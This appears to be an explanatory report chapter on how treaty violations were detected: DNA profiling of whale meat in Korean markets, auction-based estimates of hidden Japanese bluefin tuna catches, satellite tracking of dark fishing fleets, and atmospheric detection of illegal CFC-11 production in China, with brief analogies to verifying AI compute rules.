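Detecting a false report of a whale's length requires an observer on the ship. But whale meat is sold in shops and restaurants, where a biologist can buy it without the whalers' permission, much as anyone can buy access to a public AI model.

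The commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, but some whale meat could still be sold legally. South Korea has no whaling programme, but its fishers may sell a whale that dies in their nets if they report it to the maritime police. An adult minke whale could reportedly fetch up to $100,000 wholesale, which gives fishers a strong incentive to hunt whales and report them as accidental catches, or to sell them without reporting them at all.

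Biologists can identify a whale's species from one stretch of its DNA. To identify the individual whale, they combine that stretch with the animal's sex and several short sections of DNA that vary greatly between individuals. If two pieces of meat match on all of these, they almost certainly come from the same whale.

From the number of such matches, researchers can estimate how many whales they have not found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting live animals. Suppose someone nets 50 fish from a pond, clips a fin on each and puts them back. A week later the same person nets 40 fish and finds that 10 have clipped fins. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 50 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the pond:

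50 × 40 ÷ 10 = 200 fish.

If only two of the 40 had been marked, the estimate would have been 1,000. The estimate is reliable only if the marked fish mix freely with the others and no fish enter or leave the pond between the two catches.

In a market, the DNA profile does the job of the clipped fin, but new whales keep arriving and the meat of earlier ones sells out bit by bit. Baker, Cooke and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the number of whales entering trade using DNA profiling*, therefore treated the meat like a radioactive substance, with a half-life. In their model, the chance that a survey finds a particular whale is

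1 − exp(−α × exp(−βt)),

where t is the number of months since the whale reached the market, α is how heavily the survey samples fresh arrivals, and β is how fast the meat sells. If α were 0.1, a survey would have a 9.5% chance of finding a whale that had just arrived. Once half its meat had gone, the chance would be 4.9%. The team estimated β at 0.38 a month, which gives a half-life of 1.82 months.

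The researchers surveyed three Korean cities 12 times between 1999 and 2003. Of the 341 products they bought, 289 were North Pacific minke whale, from 205 individual whales. They discarded 42 products that matched another from the same outlet on the same visit, since a shop with one whale in stock will naturally sell two pieces of it. That left 247 purchases from 205 whales, so 42 were true repeats. Of these, 31 came from different outlets in the same survey and 11 from a later survey.

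The model estimated from these repeats that 827 whales entered trade over the five years, with a standard error of 164. The standard error measures how far chance in the sampling would typically move the estimate. South Korea had reported 458 whales, just below the usual 95% range, which extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 500 to 1,150.

The margin is fairly thin and depends on the model, because 205 whales on their own would be consistent with a true total of 458. When the team reran the calculation with only the repeats from later surveys, the estimate fell to 679 with a standard error of 241, which makes an honest count of 458 quite plausible.

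The method mainly assumes that surveys sample each whale in proportion to how much of its meat is still on sale, and that this amount shrinks at a steady rate. If some whales are easier to find than others, perhaps because they are larger or were sold in busier shops, repeats become too common and the estimate is too low. If traders send each whale to only one or two outlets, repeats within a survey become too rare and the estimate is too high. Two researchers tested the method on simulated versions of the Korean trade, and in most of them the estimate was 12% to 24% too low. That favours the view that South Korea's count was incomplete. However, the method can't distinguish illegal hunting from unreported accidental catches, because the meat on sale is the same.

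Japan's reported accidental catch of minke whales rose during the same period, from 29 in 2000 to 116 in 2002. In 2001 the government had begun to let fishers kill and sell whales caught in their nets, provided they registered the carcass. Baker and colleagues argue that the accidents had been happening all along and that fishers now had a reason to declare them. Fishers may also have had less reason to free a live whale.

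A single purchase can sometimes expose a violation without modelling. In 2009 investigators bought fin whale meat at a sushi restaurant in Seoul. Baker, Steel and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, matched its DNA to meat that researchers had bought in Japan in September 2007. The probability that two different fin whales would share the profile was about 7 in 100 billion. Trade in fin whale between the two countries was illegal. The team published this evidence in April 2010, less than a year after the first visit to the restaurant.

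### Registers closed to outsiders

That match was possible because Japan had killed few fin whales and researchers happened to have sampled many of them. A DNA register would make such checks routine. The whaling country records the DNA profile of every whale that may legally go on sale, and an inspector compares meat from shops with the register. If the meat has no match, it comes from a whale that nobody declared.

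Japan, Norway and Iceland keep registers. In 2010, Baker and colleagues reported that Japan and Norway opposed using market surveys to check on whaling and had not agreed to share their registers with an independent body. Anyone who wanted to search a register had to apply to the government that kept it. The team applied to Japan for access and proposed that an independent laboratory review the profiles.

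In the IWC's *Statement on the Agenda*, Iceland and Norway maintain that the commission has no authority over markets. Their delegates refuse to discuss DNA tests on products for sale, although both countries volunteer information about their registers. Japan takes the same view. The argument has some legal basis, since the convention regulates whaling and a separate treaty covers international trade in endangered species. In practice, though, it rules out comparing products on the market with the registers, which would reveal an undeclared whale.

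The information that whaling countries do volunteer looks thorough. According to the IWC's *Status of DNA Registers*, Japan had DNA profiles for all 303 whales that its commercial whalers reported catching in 2021, and Iceland had them for all 834 fin whales it caught from 2006 to 2018. But the countries declare these figures themselves, and the figures measure only how many of the listed whales a laboratory has tested. Leaving a whale off the list would not lower the percentage.

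Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Japan, Norway and Iceland are the only countries that still allow commercial whaling, according to the campaign group Humane World for Animals. The moratorium remains in force. At the commission's 2026 meeting, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have cleared the way for commercial whaling to resume, but it was withdrawn on the last day (Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

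## How is illegal fishing hidden, and what reveals it?

The whale-meat surveys used DNA to compare goods on sale with a declared catch. Investigators made a similar comparison for tuna using auction statistics and found a much larger gap.

### Too much tuna in Tokyo

Southern bluefin tuna is a valuable, long-lived fish found in the cooler southern oceans, and Japan eats most of the catch as sashimi. Australia, Japan and New Zealand set informal catch limits in 1985 and cut them by about half for 1989. The lower limits were the first to restrict Japan's longliners, which trail thousands of baited hooks on one line. The three countries later founded the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which other fishing nations joined.

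Scientists were worried about unreported catches of southern bluefin tuna by the early 1990s. In December 1996, a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in a prime fishing area that the Japanese government had closed, and identified 40 of them as Japanese. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) reports that Japan then added some rules for its own fleet, but the tuna commission introduced no independent check on catches. The commission's scientists could not agree on how much hidden catch to assume. They received an early analysis of Japanese market figures, but its backers withdrew it because the figures were hard to interpret.

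In 2005, after the Australian tuna industry raised the matter again, the Australian government ordered a new analysis of the auctions. The commission's scientists used the resulting paper but would not all agree to make it a formal meeting document. Even so, Australia and Japan agreed to a joint review by an independent panel, which reported in 2006.

The panel started from sales at the main wholesale markets and worked back to the weight of fish that Japanese ships must have caught. Clarke (2022), in *Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, a study for the commission, sets out the method as a formula. Without a small term for fresh fish, it amounts to

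catch = [(A ÷ p − X) ÷ r + E] × c.

Here A is the weight sold at the Tokyo and Yaizu markets, and p is their share of all wholesale market sales. X is the weight of farmed, imported and double-counted fish. Supermarket chains also buy directly, so r is the share of the Japanese catch that passes through wholesale markets. E is exports, and c converts the weight of gutted fish to that of whole fish.

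Suppose, using invented figures, that the two markets sell 6,000 tonnes and handle 75% of the trade, so all the markets together sell 8,000. Removing 4,000 tonnes of other fish leaves 4,000. If 80% of the catch goes through the markets, the total catch is 5,000 tonnes, or 5,750 as whole fish if c is 1.15. If only half the catch goes through the markets, the same auction records give a total of 9,200 tonnes of whole fish. A government that had declared 5,750 tonnes would look honest in the first case, but in the second it would appear to have left out 3,450 tonnes.

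The panel's members disagreed about several of these inputs, so they gave two sets of estimates. In both, unreported catches came to about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. From 1990 onwards, the hidden catch exceeded Japan's reported catch in total, and in some years it was more than twice as large.

The finding is more convincing because the method found a gap of only −3% or 7%, depending on the set of estimates, for 1984 to 1988, when the limits did not yet restrict Japanese ships. However, that result depends on the assumed share of direct sales. If more fish bypassed the markets than the panel assumed, there was also a large hidden catch in the 1980s, before the limits gave anyone a reason to conceal it.

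### Accusations, secrecy and a smaller quota

Japan admitted to much less, reporting in CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season* (2006) that its vessels had caught 7,855 tonnes that season, 1,790 more than their allocation. The auction records did not identify the ships, so they could not show who had caught the rest. But Polacheck and Davies knew of no reports of substantial fishing by outsiders in the main grounds, and the commission's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners had taken a significant share.

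Japan in turn questioned Australia's catch figures. Australian boats catch young tuna and fatten them in cages, so Australia has to estimate how much the fish weighed when they were caught. Japan's fisheries agency submitted an analysis of how fast the farmed fish appeared to grow, and members agreed to review the Australian farms at the same time. If the fish were heavier at capture than Australia estimated, Australia would have been exceeding its quota too. In 2007 the commission's scientists still listed possible bias in the 40-fish samples used to estimate those weights as a source of uncertainty.

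The commission's rules kept the market review confidential, but its main finding soon became public. In August 2006 Richard McLoughlin, the head of Australia's fisheries authority, accused Japan of illegally taking $2 billion worth of tuna while presenting itself in meetings "as pure as the driven snow". According to *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006), McLoughlin claimed that Japanese fishers and foreign suppliers had caught up to three times Japan's quota every year for 20 years. New Zealand's fisheries minister, Jim Anderton, was more guarded. In Scoop's *New Zealand deeply concerned about bluefin tuna*, he spoke only of "allegations" and said the details of both reviews were confidential while the commission considered them.

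Confidentiality may have helped to bring Japan into the review, and no member left the commission over it. But confidentiality also prevented outsiders from checking the panel's assumptions. Two years later, Polacheck and Davies still had to work from the commission's meeting reports. They wanted to warn other tuna management bodies, which also relied on Japanese logbooks.

In October 2006 the commission cut Japan's annual quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for 2007 to 2011, as CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2007) records. The other members kept their allocations. The cut totalled 15,325 tonnes over five years, less than a tenth of the estimated hidden catch. Smaller violations have sometimes led to proportionally larger reductions. Indonesia exceeded its limits by 457 tonnes in 2019 and 2020, and according to CCSBT (2025) it is offsetting the whole amount by the end of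 2026.

### Why the observers noticed nothing

Australia, Japan and New Zealand had placed observers on Japanese longliners during the years of hidden catches. Polacheck and Davies compared the logbooks with the observers' records and found that catch rates in the logbooks were, if anything, slightly higher. If the crews had been fishing legally and only writing down too few fish, their true catch rates would have been two or three times the rates in their logbooks.

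Crews are unlikely to have fished badly on purpose when observers were aboard so that records elsewhere would look normal. In New Zealand waters, observers had recently been on nearly every Japanese vessel, and catch rates there were similar to those reported nearby. Australian officials also inspected each vessel's freezers before and after it fished.

More likely, the crews misreported where they had fished or what they had caught. Japan's official season covered at most 36% of the days the authorized ships could have fished, which left plenty of time for undeclared trips. Reported fishing also rose sharply after 1989 in a part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan had never formally closed. Crews there reported catching few southern bluefin, but they reported enough fishing to account for much or all of the missing catch. Crews could also have declared southern bluefin as bigeye tuna,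 because the two are hard to tell apart once gutted and frozen. In *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna*, Polacheck (2012) described these explanations as plausible but not proven.

The observers could therefore have kept accurate records and still missed the violation. Similarly, an inspector stationed at a declared data centre could miss a forbidden training run in another building.

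### Following each fish

Before 2006, Japanese officials inspected only about 20% of southern bluefin landings. The commission had required trade documents since 2000, but not for fish that Japanese ships landed at home. This exempted the main fleet under suspicion in the main market. A register that followed AI chips only when they crossed a border would similarly miss chips that stayed in the country where they were made.

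Japan responded by giving each vessel its own quota and requiring crews to tag every southern bluefin. Ships could land the fish at only eight ports, where government inspectors checked every landing. The commission later required its documents for all catches. Since 2010, these documents have linked each tag number to the fish's weight and origin, so investigators can read a tag at an auction and look up that fish's declaration.

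Clarke advised the commission to stop using the market formula. Some inputs had not changed since 2006, although more of the fish now bypassed the auctions. When Clarke varied the inputs within realistic ranges, the estimated catch changed by up to 2,000 tonnes, or up to 5,000 under looser assumptions. The excess found in 2006 averaged about 8,500 tonnes a year, so errors of that size would not have accounted for all of it, but they could easily hide a violation as large as the one Japan admitted.

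Newer comparisons use the catch documents and Japanese customs records. CCSBT's *Distribution of Southern Bluefin Tuna in Japanese and Global markets* (2024) reports no catch above the limits for 2023. CCSBT's *Secretariat's Japanese Market Analyses 2025* (2025) found two notable gaps for 2024. Japanese customs recorded 870 tonnes less Australian tuna than the catch documents did, and 177 tonnes more Korean tuna. Undeclared fish would be expected to make the customs figure higher, which fits only the Korean gap, and in 2019 the Korean customs figure was almost 300 tonnes lower than the documents showed. Delays and coding errors may explain the gaps. For years the documents had listed thousands of tonnes of frozen Australian tuna as fresh, which made the separate totals for fresh and frozen fish useless for this check.

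### China's missing surplus

Chinese officials had a reason to report too many fish, because their promotion could depend on meeting production targets, much as Soviet whalers' bonuses did. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles the world's fishing statistics, had to rely largely on the figures governments sent it.

In 2001 Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly, fisheries scientists at the University of British Columbia, compared those statistics with their own predictions for each part of the ocean. They made the predictions using a database they had built of past catches and local conditions, including depth and coral reefs. Newsweek (2002) reported that the predictions were accurate in most places but fell far below the official figures in China. For 1999 China had reported about 10.1 million tonnes, while the prediction was about 5.5 million.

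A prediction is weaker evidence than a shipload of undeclared fish, because Chinese waters might really have been unusual. But *The Marine Fisheries of China*, a report from the same research programme, found that the official catches implied that the Chinese coastal shelf was almost as productive as the waters off Peru, where cold, nutrient-rich water feeds enormous shoals of anchovy. Other Chinese food statistics showed similar exaggeration. The central government had also announced a policy of zero growth in catches, partly to remove the reward for inflated reports. That might have stopped the exaggeration, but it also gave local officials a new figure to match in their reports.

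China's share of the world catch was so large that the error hid a global decline. The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures* explained that official figures showed the world catch still growing slowly, while corrected figures showed it falling since 1988. Richard Grainger, the head of FAO's fisheries data unit, told Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* that the alleged discrepancies mattered mainly for China's coastal fisheries, since China was not an important exporter of food fish. His point addresses the effect on supplies elsewhere, but not the false impression that the world's fishing was sustainable.

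### How ships hide their catch

Many large vessels broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system meant to prevent collisions. A captain can switch off the ship's transmitter or broadcast a false position. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) identified more than 55,000 gaps in AIS signals between 2017 and 2019 that looked deliberate, and estimated that these gaps hid up to 6% of fishing vessels' activity. Radar satellites can find a ship that isn't broadcasting, even at night or through cloud, because they send out microwaves and record the echo from the hull. Other satellites detect the powerful lamps that boats use to attract squid.

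Transfers at sea make the origin of fish harder to establish. A refrigerated cargo ship collects the catch of several boats, which can then stay at sea for months. Illegal fish may end up in the same hold as legal fish. If both ships are broadcasting their positions, their tracks show a long, slow meeting. Otherwise, investigators may have to wait until the cargo ship reaches port and compare its load with the catch documents.

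Owners also rename a ship, register it under another flag or sell it to a shell company. Its International Maritime Organization number, if it has one, never changes, so port inspectors can use it to check the ship against lists of known offenders. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, member countries require foreign fishing vessels to ask permission before they enter port. A country with sufficient proof that a ship has fished illegally must refuse it entry or let it in only to inspect it and take action. Because the agreement is aimed at foreign ships, it would not by itself have covered Japanese tuna boats landing their catch in Japan.

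Crews can also land a restricted species under another species' name. Requiring documents for the restricted species helps only if the other species needs them too, so CCSBT proposed a common documentation scheme for bigeye and all three species of bluefin.

Trade statistics are another way to check the species and quantities declared. In 2012 Antonius Gagern and colleagues calculated the whole-fish weight of Atlantic bluefin tuna traded as fillets and loins. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012), a campaigning fact sheet, cites their analysis as evidence that catches greatly exceeded the quotas. Meanwhile, the body that manages Atlantic tuna was assessing the stock on the assumption that there had been no illegal fishing in recent years.

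### The fleet off North Korea

Satellite images are most useful when researchers can combine several kinds. *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park et al., 2020) used four sources to study waters where few vessels were broadcasting. AIS broadcasts identified some ships and showed where they had come from. Radar found large metal vessels, and night-light images found the squid boats. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize pair trawlers, which drag a net between them, in detailed daylight photographs.

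The team counted more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. It used the time these ships spent fishing and estimated catch rates to calculate that they caught over 164,000 tonnes of squid in the two years, about as much as Japan and South Korea combined. The vessel count is more certain than the catch estimate because satellites could not observe the catch directly.

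UN sanctions adopted in 2017 banned North Korea from selling fishing rights. If North Korea sold the ships permission after that, the sale broke the sanctions, and if it gave no permission, the ships were fishing unlawfully in its waters. The researchers needed this legal background to interpret what the satellites had recorded, because the missing signals did not make the fishing illegal.

### Most untracked vessels are not proven offenders

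*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) extended the method to coastal waters around the world. It used neural networks to find ships in radar images from 2017 to 2021 and identify which were fishing vessels, then checked whether each ship matched the expected position of one broadcasting on AIS. About three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels had no match. Public tracking data had suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but most of the fishing vessels in the images were in Asia. The study covered little of the high seas, and its images often missed small boats.

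Many of these vessels were probably operating lawfully. Countries set different rules on which fishing boats must carry AIS, and some use separate trackers that report only to the government. Signals get lost in crowded waters, and some captains switch AIS off to avoid pirates or hide good fishing spots from competitors. Where most of the fleet is untracked, a missing signal is weak evidence of illegal fishing. A ship can also exceed its quota while broadcasting its position accurately.

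Satellite evidence of a violation is stronger where the rules are simple. Two studies published in July 2025 looked at industrial fishing in protected areas of the sea. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin et al., 2025) reported industrial fishing vessels in 47% of the areas examined, and about two-thirds of those vessels were untracked. Raynor and colleagues (2025) studied only strictly protected areas and gave their conclusion in their title, *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*. The results differ largely because many protected areas legally allow some industrial fishing. In a strictly closed area, one fishing vessel in an image is reason enough to investigate. Elsewhere, an investigator would first need to know the vessel's licence, gear and catch.

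### People and cameras on deck

An observer can see the catch that satellites cannot, but most longliners sail without one. Several bodies that manage tuna fishing have long asked for observers on only about 5% of longline fishing. Japan's southern bluefin fleet now has much higher coverage. In 2024 its 20 scientific observers watched 31.3% of the hooks in the main fishing areas, according to *Review of Japanese Southern Bluefin Tuna Fisheries in 2024* (Itoh, Iwano and colleagues, 2025). Even if every ship in a scheme carries an observer, the scheme misses ships that never joined. Every legal toothfish vessel in Antarctic waters carries an observer, yet the early illegal catches there were substantial. Polacheck and Davies credit a combination of controls, rather than observers alone, with reducing them.

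Observers also live for weeks or months with the crews they monitor, often far from help. Some crews have offered observers bribes or threatened them. In 2015 Keith Davis, an experienced American observer, disappeared from a cargo ship that was collecting tuna in the Pacific, and investigators never established what happened. Even without threats, an observer who depends on the crew for food and safety has reason to avoid a quarrel.

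Cameras remove some of that pressure because the reviewer is ashore. In Australia, sensors on the fishing gear help start the recording, and reviewers compare a sample of the footage with the logbook. The crew don't know in advance which hauls reviewers will choose, so any entry might be checked. Emery and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers following the implementation of electronic monitoring in Australian Commonwealth fisheries*, compared logbooks from before and after Australia introduced the system. They found that tuna longliners began to report more discarded fish and more accidental captures of protected animals.

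New Zealand saw a similar change. In 2024 its fisheries ministry compared what the first 127 inshore vessels with cameras had reported before and after the cameras were installed. Reported dolphin captures rose almost sevenfold, reported albatross captures rose 3.5-fold, and the reported quantity of discarded fish rose 46%. Crews had probably been leaving many captures and discards out of their earlier reports. A real increase in all three categories is unlikely, because cameras give crews a reason to avoid such accidents. Still, dolphin captures are rare, so chance can change that ratio a good deal, and the animals' numbers and movements also vary from year to year.

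## How was secret production of the banned gas CFC-11 discovered?

CFC-11 is much harder to hide than a dead dolphin thrown overboard, because it stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world. Scientists can therefore measure it from a remote island without the makers' cooperation. In 2018 such measurements showed that somebody was probably producing the gas in large quantities, eight years after the Montreal Protocol's final deadline for stopping. Chemists, campaigners and Chinese inspectors then worked out much about where and why it was being made, but they never identified most of the producers.

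### Why foam makers went back to a banned gas

The illegal producers sold CFC-11 mainly to makers of insulating foam. To make rigid polyurethane foam, a manufacturer mixes two liquids that react and give off heat. A third liquid, the blowing agent, boils in that heat and fills the mixture with bubbles before it hardens. Much of the gas stays trapped in the bubbles, where it slows heat passing through a wall. CFC-11 works very well as a blowing agent because it boils at about 24°C and conducts little heat.

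The legal substitute in China was HCFC-141b, which harms ozone less but is also being phased out under the protocol. Factories probably switched back to CFC-11 because HCFC-141b had become more expensive, according to *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024). Its price rose after China tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began to withdraw HCFC-141b in 2013. If this is right, a withdrawal that the treaty required helped create a market for a more harmful gas. One factory owner told The New York Times, "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent", as reported in The China Project's *Reports confirm ozone-killing substance in Chinese factories* (2018).

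The chemistry is old and fairly simple. A producer reacts carbon tetrachloride, a liquid, with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces one of its four chlorine atoms with fluorine:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

The reaction that makes CFC-11 (CCl₃F) produces CFC-12, another banned gas, if it goes one step further. The raw material, carbon tetrachloride, is easy to get because some chemical plants unavoidably make it as a by-product and can legally sell it as feedstock. An illegal producer had to divert some of this supply and hide the equipment.

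Chinese officials found three such hiding places. The government described them in the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated unedited. One plant, in Liaoning province, stood behind a seafood-processing workshop. It held two sets of equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, but no production records. Another occupied an idle building at a machinery firm in Henan province. Officials demolished both in July 2018. In May 2019 they found the third in a resin maker's disused workshop, also in Henan.

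The gas then reached foam factories in a blend called "white agent", which also contains flame retardants and other additives, according to UPI (2018). Inspectors had to test a barrel of white agent to know whether it contained CFC-11. Yang writes that Chinese regulators had not expected the gas to return and lacked the equipment and procedures to look for it. They often inspected the country's roughly 50 registered producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but the foam industry was made up of many small firms that were expensive to police.

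### A gas that was disappearing too slowly

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) samples air at 12 remote sites, including the South Pole. About once a week, staff fill a pair of flasks when the wind brings clean air, and a laboratory in Colorado analyses the contents. No CFC producer handles the samples, so they provide independent evidence.

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 0.8% a year. Scientists had expected the fall to speed up as old foam and equipment lost their gas. After 2012 it slowed by about half instead. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, worked out what this implied about emissions. The principle is a mass balance for the whole atmosphere:

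emissions = change in atmospheric stock + (stock ÷ lifetime)

The lifetime is the average time the gas survives before sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks it up. If the lifetime is 52 years, 1/52 of the gas in the atmosphere, or about 1.9%, breaks up each year. When the amount falls by less than that, new emissions must be making up the difference.

As an illustration, call the average stock in 2002–2012 100 units. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, a review for the parties to the protocol, give a yearly decline of 0.8% for that period and about 0.5% for 2014–2018. At those rates, the average stock in the later period would be about 94 units:

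2002–2012: −0.8 + (100 ÷ 52) = 1.1 units a year

2014–2018: −0.5 + (94 ÷ 52) = 1.3 units a year

Emissions therefore rose by about a fifth, even while the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model, with separate boxes for the northern lower atmosphere, the southern lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, and a CFC-11 lifetime of 57.5 years. They estimated that emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

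Nobody knows the lifetime exactly, and plausible values run from 43 to 67 years. This uncertainty has little effect on the calculated increase, because an error that affects both periods equally mostly cancels out. With a lifetime of 67 years, the illustration would give 0.7 units for the first period and 0.9 for the second, so the increase would still be about 0.2 units.

A change in the atmosphere between the two periods would not cancel out. Winds carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. If those winds had weakened, the concentration would have fallen more slowly even without new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models driven by recorded weather, and found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

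They could not account for all of it, partly because the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Most industrial gases come from the northern hemisphere and take about a year to mix into the southern one, so a new northern source widens the difference. In the models, the difference grew only if emissions rose.

A third clue came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where polluted air from eastern Asia arrives every autumn. Since 2009, concentrations of two other industrial chemicals, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, had risen and fallen together as plumes passed. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Montzka and colleagues traced the winds backwards and found that the air in the samples richest in these gases had come from eastern Asia.

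The increase in emissions began in 2013, but the team took years to distinguish it from natural variation. In 2016 it was still asking at scientific conferences whether the uneven decline in CFC-11 levels came from emissions or from changes in the atmosphere. Its paper appeared in May 2018.

### Could old foam have been the source?

Scientists had to rule out the possibility that emissions had risen without anyone breaking the rules. Buildings, refrigerators and landfills still contained about a million tonnes or more of CFC-11, mostly in foam that manufacturers had made legally. This store, known as the "bank", could have begun to leak faster, perhaps because people were demolishing old buildings.

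Leaks from old foam and equipment were an implausible explanation for the rise in emissions. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet on the study, calculates that the share of this stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double within a decade, from 3.5% to 7%. Demolishing buildings releases the gas from their foam, but demolition increases gradually. It should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

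Estimates of the bank in 2018 range from 900,000 to 2.3 million tonnes, which weakens this argument because a smaller percentage of a larger bank would have to leak to explain the emissions. But the bank would still be shrinking, because nobody was supposed to be adding to it, so rising emissions would require it to leak faster whatever its original size.

Montzka and colleagues also considered accidental production. Factories can generate some CFC-11 while making HCFC-22, but the team expected the quantities to be small and companies to capture nearly all of the gas. In 2019 the protocol's technology panel also found it unlikely that past production could explain the emissions (TEAP (2019)). It thought a return to CFC-11 in new refrigeration equipment was unlikely too.

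Later evidence came from carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of it rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back. Demolishing old insulation would not explain this pattern, but a factory making CFC-11 could easily leak carbon tetrachloride. Other chemical plants leak it too, so this supports the case for new production without proving it.

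### From eastern Asia to two provinces

Measurements from Hawaii can't precisely locate a source in Asia, because plumes spread out and mix as they cross the Pacific. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two stations much closer to the source, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Their instruments take readings often enough to record individual plumes as short rises above the background level.

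To work back from a plume to its source, researchers need a transport model, a computer simulation that uses weather records to calculate where the air has been. For each region it also gives the amount by which a certain level of emissions there would raise the station's reading. Suppose there are only two regions, A and B, whose emissions are in thousands of tonnes a year. In one plume, each unit from A adds 2 parts per trillion to the reading and each unit from B adds 1, and the station measures 8 above background. In a second plume, which took a different route, the contributions are 1 and 3, and the station measures 9:

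2A + B = 8

A + 3B = 9

The only solution is A = 3 and B = 2. Real studies cover far more than two regions, and both the wind data and the readings contain errors, so many different maps of emissions fit the data almost equally well. Researchers start with a plausible map and adjust it to fit the measurements, so the result depends partly on their method. Rigby and colleagues used two transport models, each with two statistical methods, to avoid relying on one set of assumptions.

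They estimated that emissions from eastern China rose from 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 13,400 in 2014–2017, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase of 7,000 tonnes a year has a standard deviation of 3,000, so it could well have been 4,000 or 10,000. It accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The team found no significant increase in any other region with suitable measurements.

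The method could not locate the emissions more precisely than that. Rigby told Eos that the team couldn't say whether the gas came from one place or several. The two stations could detect emissions only from eastern China, where about 35% of the country's population lives. The unexplained part of the increase may have come from elsewhere in China or from another country. Rigby pointed out that India, Africa and South America lacked adequate monitoring.

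CFC-11 emissions can also come from places that do not produce the gas. By industry estimates, a plant that makes CFC-11 loses 4% to 10% of it, while foam makers lose 17% to 50% of what they use during manufacture. Foam factories in Shandong could therefore have released most of the gas that the stations detected, even if their supplier was in another province.

### What the companies told investigators

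Air samples can't show which companies are responsible or why they broke the rules. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in London and Washington, set out to learn both soon after the first study appeared. Its undercover investigators approached Chinese suppliers and foam makers online. Global Insulation reported that they contacted 25 companies and that 18 confirmed using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It*, published in July 2018, places the 18 in ten provinces. It came out ten months before Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search to eastern China.

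The companies made little effort to hide what they were doing from people they took for customers, and EIA's Avipsa Mahapatra told UPI that they were "quite blasé" about it. Several producers and traders said they chose CFC-11 for its price and quality. EIA reported that some traders made the gas themselves, while others bought it from factories whose locations they would not disclose. They also said they could easily export it in ready-mixed foam ingredients, so some of it may have escaped in other countries.

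EIA used what the companies said to estimate that the industry had emitted between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. This is close to the global increase that Montzka and colleagues had calculated from air measurements, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because EIA already knew their figure when it made its estimate. The 25 companies were also not a random sample, because investigators had found them online. Traders also have a reason to tell customers that everyone in the industry buys the product.

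The evidence against particular companies was better. In November 2018, EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reported that independent laboratory tests had found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated. The tests confirmed that these companies had used the gas but did not show how many others had.

### China's account

EIA handed out its report at a meeting of the protocol's members in Vienna in July 2018. On the last day, China's delegation denounced it as "baseless accusations" drawn from unreliable sources on social media. Yang, who was there, recorded that the delegates praised the atmospheric study but suggested that scientists could warn the governments concerned before publishing. A warning might have brought inspectors to the factories sooner, but it would also have given anyone who wanted to protect a local firm time to act.

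In August the Chinese embassy in London reported the results of official checks on 19 foam companies. Inspectors had found CFC-11 at one company and no CFCs at 12, and were still investigating the other six. They had also found two illegal producers. In its reply to the embassy, *Illegal CFC-11 production*, EIA welcomed these findings as confirmation that the trade existed.

One of the 13 completed checks came back positive, which is hard to reconcile with 18 of 25 companies admitting that they used CFC-11. Some firms may have boasted to investigators about a product they rarely used. Others had time to clear their stocks, because the atmospheric study and the press reports about Chinese factories came out before most of the checks. EIA's laboratory results suggest that at least some of the admissions were true.

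Between August and October 2018 the environment ministry inspected 1,172 companies nationwide and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten. After laboratory retests it fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 per company. A second campaign in the summer of 2019 covered 656 companies, and the ministry sent samples from 37 of them for retesting.

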